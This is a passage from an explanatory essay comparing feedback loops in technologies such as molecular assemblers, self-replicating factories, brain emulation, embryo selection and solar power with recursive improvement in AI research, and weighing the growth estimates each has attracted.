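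Nobody has built an assembler of either kind. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that molecular "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one at a time. Drexler answered that enzymes build molecules without fingers, and Smalley responded that enzymes work in water and make a limited range of things. A 2006 review by the US National Academies found that nobody could reliably predict how fast such systems would eventually run or how many errors they would make, which leaves the second and third questions open. Chemists have since made real molecular machines. One from the University of Manchester, reported in 2017, moves a molecular arm to make any of four products, but it cannot make another arm. Most products sold as nanotechnology are materials and coatings, which share a name with Drexler's proposal but involve no feedback.

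### Factories that build factories

Self-replicating machines can be large. In 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would weigh 100 tons, use lunar soil and sunlight, and build a copy of itself in a year. The designers worried most about **closure**, the share of its own parts that such a factory can make. If it can make 96% of its weight and the other 4% must come from Earth, every ton of imports supports 25 tons of factory. That is a very good ratio, but the number of factories can then grow only as fast as the imports do.

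World industry as a whole already has complete closure, because it makes every machine it uses. But it also needs people, whose numbers grow slowly and now hardly at all. At 3% growth, industry takes about 23 years to double. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, proposes removing this dependence on people. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would replace them and build more robots, and eventually manufacturing would reach the molecular precision that Drexler envisioned.

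In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider the case for recursive self-improvement stronger in physical industry than in software, even though factories are much slower than programs. This follows from the growth law. If twice as many robots and factories can build twice as many new ones, p is 1 even without new ideas, and any improvement in the robots raises it above 1. Software doesn't start at p = 1, because copying a program doesn't make it better. Its progress depends entirely on new ideas, which get harder to find.

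The argument assumes that nothing else runs short. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week and the natural resources that would limit such growth. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* presents a more cautious estimate by the physicist Damon Binder, who used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He finds that if labour cost nothing, the economy could double roughly every year, even with heavy regulation, and ten such doublings would make it about a thousand times as large.

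Binder's method improves on a bare analogy because the tables record what factories consume. But they describe today's economy, in which people also do work that isn't listed as an input, such as noticing that a delivery is wrong. Removing wages from the accounts does not show that machines can do this work. The estimate is best read as how fast machines could produce more machines once they can do all the work involved.

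Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. Humanoid robot production is growing much faster, with about 16,000 made in 2025 and a doubling time of six months. At that pace, output would reach 500,000 a year after about two and a half years, when it would be limited by a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise this limit in response to demand. This is a small example of the closure problem, since a shortage of one part can limit production of the whole robot.

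The rapid growth in humanoid robots is also weak evidence of an industrial explosion, because it comes from investors' money and a low starting point. People still do much of the work of making robots. A better sign would be a fall in the human hours that go into each robot factory, followed by shorter construction times.

### Copied brains and selected embryos

Hanson, who made fun of the idea that one insight could improve everything, has an account of explosive growth that doesn't need one. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he works out the economics of emulated brains. Companies would copy the best workers, and the copies would help make more computers to run more copies. He estimates that such an economy might double about every month.

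Hanson's forecast relies on factories being able to produce labour. Today a company can buy another machine in weeks but has to wait two decades for another adult. If factories can make both workers and machines, the number of workers no longer depends on birth rates. The minds need not improve, so objections to Chalmers's proportionality thesis do not affect this forecast, which depends on how quickly factories can make computers, on energy and cooling, and on whether emulation is possible.

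The last condition is still far off. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what each neuron does. AI systems have begun to supply labour that developers can copy, so Hanson's economics may apply to them sooner than to emulations. However, he based his forecast on workers with the full range of human abilities.

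Genetic enhancement also has a real feedback loop. More intelligent people might become better geneticists, who could find better ways to enhance the next generation. Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11 or 12 IQ points if scientists learned to predict intelligence from genes much better than they could at the time. Another group put the gain at only about 2.5 points with the genetic predictors available in 2019.

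The length of each round matters more than either figure. A child takes about 25 years to become a researcher, so a century allows only four rounds. If every round made researchers 10% better, the fourth generation would be 46% better than the first parents. Chalmers's 49 rounds would take more than 1,200 years. Ord's result on generation times implies that even much larger gains could not produce a singularity if each round still took 25 years.

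Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a way to speed up selection. Scientists might grow eggs and sperm from embryonic cells, combine them, choose the best of the new embryos and repeat, without waiting for anyone to be born. Several rounds of selection might then fit into a few years. This would raise the gain per generation, but the feedback that the argument requires would be almost as slow as before, because the improved people would have to grow up before they could improve the method. It is easy to mistake the fast laboratory cycle for this much longer one.

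### Electricity and solar power

Electricity changed the economy as much as any technology on this list, but it didn't cause runaway growth. In 1899 electric motors provided about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and by 1919 they provided more than half. Factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one big motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The economic historian Paul David found that productivity rose quickly only in the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

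Generators supply electricity to the factories that make more generators. But having more electricity did little to improve generator design, because a shortage of electricity wasn't holding it back. The spread of electric power also had an obvious limit, because a factory that has electrified all its machines has none left to convert.

Solar power looks more like a runaway. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total capacity ever produced has doubled. Lower prices attract buyers, manufacturers learn to make panels more cheaply as they produce more, and prices fall again. The growth law can show how strong this feedback is. For price cuts alone to keep growth exponential, yearly sales must double whenever total capacity does, so a 20% price cut has to double sales. If it raises them by only 50%, p is about 0.6 and growth is slower than exponential. Solar capacity has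 grown roughly exponentially for decades, but partly because of subsidies and rising demand for electricity.

Solar panels form a second loop. A panel generates the energy used to make it in about a year and then lasts for 25 years or more, so it could supply the energy to make some 25 others, a far higher factor than Chicago Pile-1 ever had. This doesn't lead to explosive growth, because a panel maker also needs factories, workers, land, grid connections and customers, which extra energy doesn't provide.

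Neither loop makes the designer more capable. Solar cells have become much more efficient because engineers redesigned them, but free electricity would not make those engineers any cleverer. Cheap power could still affect AI by making data centres cheaper to run, but the loop would then be in AI development rather than in solar power.

### Comparing the answers

The table includes AI research for comparison.

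| Technology | Does its output make more of it? | Gain per cycle | Length of cycle | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, in a pile | Yes | 0.06% in the first pile | Under 0.1 seconds | Control rods |
| Fission, in a bomb | Yes | About two fissions from each one | 0.01 microseconds | The fuel flies apart |
| Burning atmosphere | Only in theory | Smaller than the loss | Not relevant | Heat escapes as radiation |
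| Assemblers | Yes, if anyone can build them | Doubling, by assumption | About 17 minutes, by assumption | Chemicals and energy |
| Self-replicating factories | Partly, with human workers | Doubling, once automated | About a year, by one estimate | Missing parts and resources |
| Brain emulation | Yes, if it works | Doubling, through copying | About a month, by Hanson's estimate | Computers and energy |
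| Genetic enhancement | Weakly | A few IQ points | About 25 years | Law, biology and slow childhoods |
| Solar power | Weakly | 20% off the price per doubling | A few years | Demand, land and grids |
| AI research | Partly, and increasingly | Disputed | Months | Chips, experiments and harder ideas |

The argument applies to a technology whose output is what limits its production. Nuclear fission meets this condition because it releases the neutrons that sustain it, and emulated workers would meet it in an economy short of labour. Solar panels produce a large surplus of energy, but they don't meet the condition because energy isn't what limits their production. AI research meets it to the extent that thinking limits the research, which is why the dispute over scarce computing power matters so much.

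A gain above the threshold and a short cycle are then enough for explosive growth, even if the product never improves. Good's conclusion also requires the product to improve. Among these technologies, only AI research relies mainly on redesign, though robots or emulations could add it by doing their own research. Evidence from fission or bacteria therefore supports the claim that copying can produce runaway growth, but has little bearing on whether successive gains in intelligence would be sustained.

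Other comparisons share only vocabulary with the singularity argument. "Exponential" accurately describes the growth of solar power for now, but it also describes a savings account, just as "self-replicating" applies to both bacteria and families. Such words suggest a kind of outcome without specifying the gain or the length of the cycle, and "grey goo" frightened people for years before anyone could supply either. Sceptics can also misuse the comparison by concluding that a technology will change little because it has no runaway loop, although electric motors transformed factories within a generation without one.
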